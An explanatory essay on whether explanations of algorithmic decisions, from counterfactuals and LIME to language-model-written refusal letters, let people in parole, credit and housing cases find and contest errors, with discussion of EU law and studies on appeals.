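Both standards come from the board, which wants to release people who won't reoffend and has chosen how much risk to accept. Most disputes never reach a court, so it helps if the man can show that the board broke its own rules. The framework leaves out objections to those rules, for instance that 40% is too strict or that the arrest data reflect biased policing.

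### What an explanation and common sense can prove

Some legal scholars hope that people can find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant's request for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one for 1,382. LIME also showed that a larger request counted in the applicant's favour.

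Asking for more money shouldn't make someone a safer borrower, so the tree must have been wrong either to refuse the smaller loan or to approve the larger one. The explanation doesn't show which. The tree was also a poor model. It classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%.

The mathematical counterexample can be restated as a parole case. Suppose a prisoner's true chance of staying out of trouble equals the share of a training programme he has completed, and the board releases anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. The model's estimate rises twice as fast as the true chance over the first half of the programme, then falls over the second half.

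| Completed (and true chance) | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| 26% | 52% | refuse | release |
| 49% | 98% | refuse | release |
| 60% | 80% | release | release |
| 74% | 52% | release | release |
| 80% | 40% | release | refuse |

The man who has completed 20% learns from a counterfactual that the model would have released him at 26%. He objects that the board should treat such similar men alike. He is right, but the board should refuse both. The man at 80% was also refused, and he learns that the model would have released him at 74%. His refusal is a mistake. Each man knows only that someone much like him would get the opposite decision, so neither can tell whether his own refusal is the mistake.

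LIME proves even less. For the man at 60%, it shows that more training lowers his estimate, which makes no sense. The estimate is wrong, but the decision is right for him and for men who have completed a similar share of the programme. An anchor might be the rule that the model releases everyone who has completed between 26% and 74% of the programme. A reader who knows that completing less than half isn't enough can tell that the model wrongly releases some men, but that doesn't make its decision about the man at 60% wrong.

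All this assumes that common sense is correct, but it is sometimes wrong. For example, a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise very similar.

Huang and Grote propose a lower standard, which counts a decision as contestable if the person can show a serious possibility of error. Such evidence would be enough to trigger a review, even if it weren't strong enough to overturn the decision. The loan applicant could probably meet that standard. But nearly every model makes some errors, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a board that reviewed every case similar to one the model gets wrong might have to review most of its cases.

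### Three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision

The man with the 45% estimate could use any of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept.

Suppose a prisoner's file wrongly lists three prior offences because one belongs to another man with the same name. If he can rerun the model with two priors and his estimated risk of reoffending drops to 35%, the board should release him unless it doubts the model it relies on. Glenn Rodriguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but had no way to rerun the model with the correct one.

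**Models that disagree.** Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed. Suppose they train ten equally accurate models with different choices, and four would release the man while six would refuse him. Whatever the right answer is, at least four models are wrong about him. If a share $q$ of the models would release him, then

$$P(\text{a randomly chosen model is wrong about him})\ge\min(q,\,1-q)$$

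which is 40% here. This is a good reason to doubt the refusal, but it isn't the probability that the refusal is wrong, because the six models that refuse him may be the ones that are right. The theorem also doesn't settle how much disagreement should be enough for a reversal. And agreement proves little in parole, where all ten models would have learned only from prisoners whom a board released.

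The man has finished drug treatment and has a job offer, but the model uses neither fact. Suppose police rearrest 45% of men with his record, but only 25% of those who have also finished treatment and have a job offer. The board should then release him, even though the model used his record correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are accurate.

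In practice nobody has the 25% figure, because the model's data don't include those facts. The man has to argue that they matter, and the board has to judge his argument. In Louisiana he might not get the chance, since a moderate or high TIGER score rules out a hearing.

Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to show people their data, let them test a limited number of changes, report how much equally good models disagree, and accept further evidence. They say the GDPR arguably gives people these rights already, since it lets them express their point of view and contest a decision. Their argument relies partly on recital 71, which isn't binding, and the CJEU's judgments on credit scoring didn't establish rights this broad.

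Training extra models and answering every submission would cost money, and access to the model might reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't afford to let people contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

### When another company holds the evidence

According to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its software may record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Suppliers also update their models, so a system may behave differently in autumn than it did in spring.

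A parole board that buys its scores from a supplier could still show the man his file and listen to new facts. But it probably couldn't train nine more models, and it could rerun his case properly only if the supplier had kept the version of the model that scored him. Otherwise, a lower score might come from an update to the model instead of the corrected entry. A contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions would help him more than a better explanation method.

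### What explanations can still do

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* that explanations are the minimum people need to detect mistakes and seek redress. It wants the EU to connect the right to an explanation with the right to complain.

An explanation can reveal that a decision was based on wrong data. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level, and she knows that hers is already lower, she has found the mistake. But the bank might equally have told her about some other change that would have led to approval, and she might then have missed the mistake. Asking her to check her record is a more reliable way to find it.

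If someone finds several mistakes, though, counterfactual explanations can show which ones are worth disputing.

An explanation can also help someone notice which missing fact matters. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, presumably since vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Once he knows that his diet changed the prediction, he can explain why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, though he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to do so.

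Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. "You would have got an interview if you had been white" may alone be enough to challenge a rejection, but it is hard to get the employer to disclose it. It may also be true that the applicant would have got the interview with another year of experience, and an employer with something to hide will mention only that.

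Checking one trait at a time can miss bias, because a model might favour white men without favouring all white people or all men. Five yes/no traits can be changed in 31 different combinations. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

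### True reasons that don't help

Language models increasingly write the explanations people receive when rules lead to a refusal. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation written by the language model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

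Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, for US benefits and for access to computer systems, into programs that can calculate how any change to the facts of a case would affect the decision. Twenty language models then explained refusals under these rules. When a refusal had more than one reason, the test was whether changing the facts cited in the explanation could reverse it. For models with 8 billion to 21 billion parameters, changing those facts could reverse the refusal in 23% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. For the leading commercial models, the figure was 92% to 99%, but it averaged only 84% when there were at least four independent reasons.

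These figures are generous because they count any change to the cited facts, including changes not suggested in the explanation. Three of the smaller models also gave applicants specific changes to make, but making exactly those changes worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't catch this problem. Among explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% still left the person with a refusal. Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate of the weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

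The study is about recourse, but the same logic applies to appeals. If the family proved that the housing agency had overstated the family's assets, it still would not get a home. A person who wants to contest a decision needs to be told every reason that would be enough for a refusal, or at least warned that there are others.

### Whether technical explanations meet the legal duty

Lawyers disagree about whether the output of an explanation method satisfies European law. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply without giving its customers anything they can use. In earlier research that Górski cites, people who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were unsure how to interpret it. Lawyers work with facts, evidence and arguments, but the methods gave them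 passages with some words highlighted.

Górski compares a credit decision with a court ruling. A judge has to justify the ruling, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired while deciding the case. Reporting that an expert reached that conclusion isn't enough to justify it. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score to refuse credit should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

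A borrower could answer such an argument more easily than a list of feature scores. But a bank could write a convincing justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds, and that justification would not meet the CJEU's "actually applied" standard. Górski suggests language models could draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them. Given what Arunkumar V found, a bank would also need to check each draft against the rules behind the decision.

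*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match requirements that a legal expert drew from the AI Act's duties. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive separate requirements from data protection, product safety, liability and fiduciary duties, so a company can't assume that one explanation will meet every duty.

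In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts gave mixed opinions of real explanations, and the researchers couldn't conclude that any of the explanation methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' opinions depended closely on whether an explanation let people exercise their rights, which is also the main concern of Górski and of Freiesleben and colleagues.

The legal commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the CJEU's 2025 judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions. It argues that the judgment makes independent checks harder by limiting technical disclosure and imposing a burdensome procedure for trade secrets.

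### When explanations discourage appeals

An explanation can also make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on a seven-point scale. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Average confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one.

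Whether this is good depends on which people decide not to appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal, whether or not the ruling was wrong. Courts then hear 450 hopeless appeals and 50 justified ones. If explanations reduced both kinds of appeal by a fifth, courts would hear 90 fewer hopeless appeals, but ten more wrong rulings would stand. If explanations instead helped people see whether they had a case, there would be fewer hopeless appeals and perhaps more justified ones.

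The published averages don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones, and imagining a ruling is very different from living with one. But one result suggests that explanations could lead people to trust a wrong ruling. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can make people feel respected with a clear and courteous letter whether or not the ruling is right.

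*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between correcting errors and respecting people's dignity as reasons for letting them contest a ruling. Explanations that make people feel respected but less willing to appeal might serve their dignity while leaving more errors uncorrected. A court could test this by giving explanations to a random half of losing parties, then having other judges review a sample of unappealed rulings from both groups.
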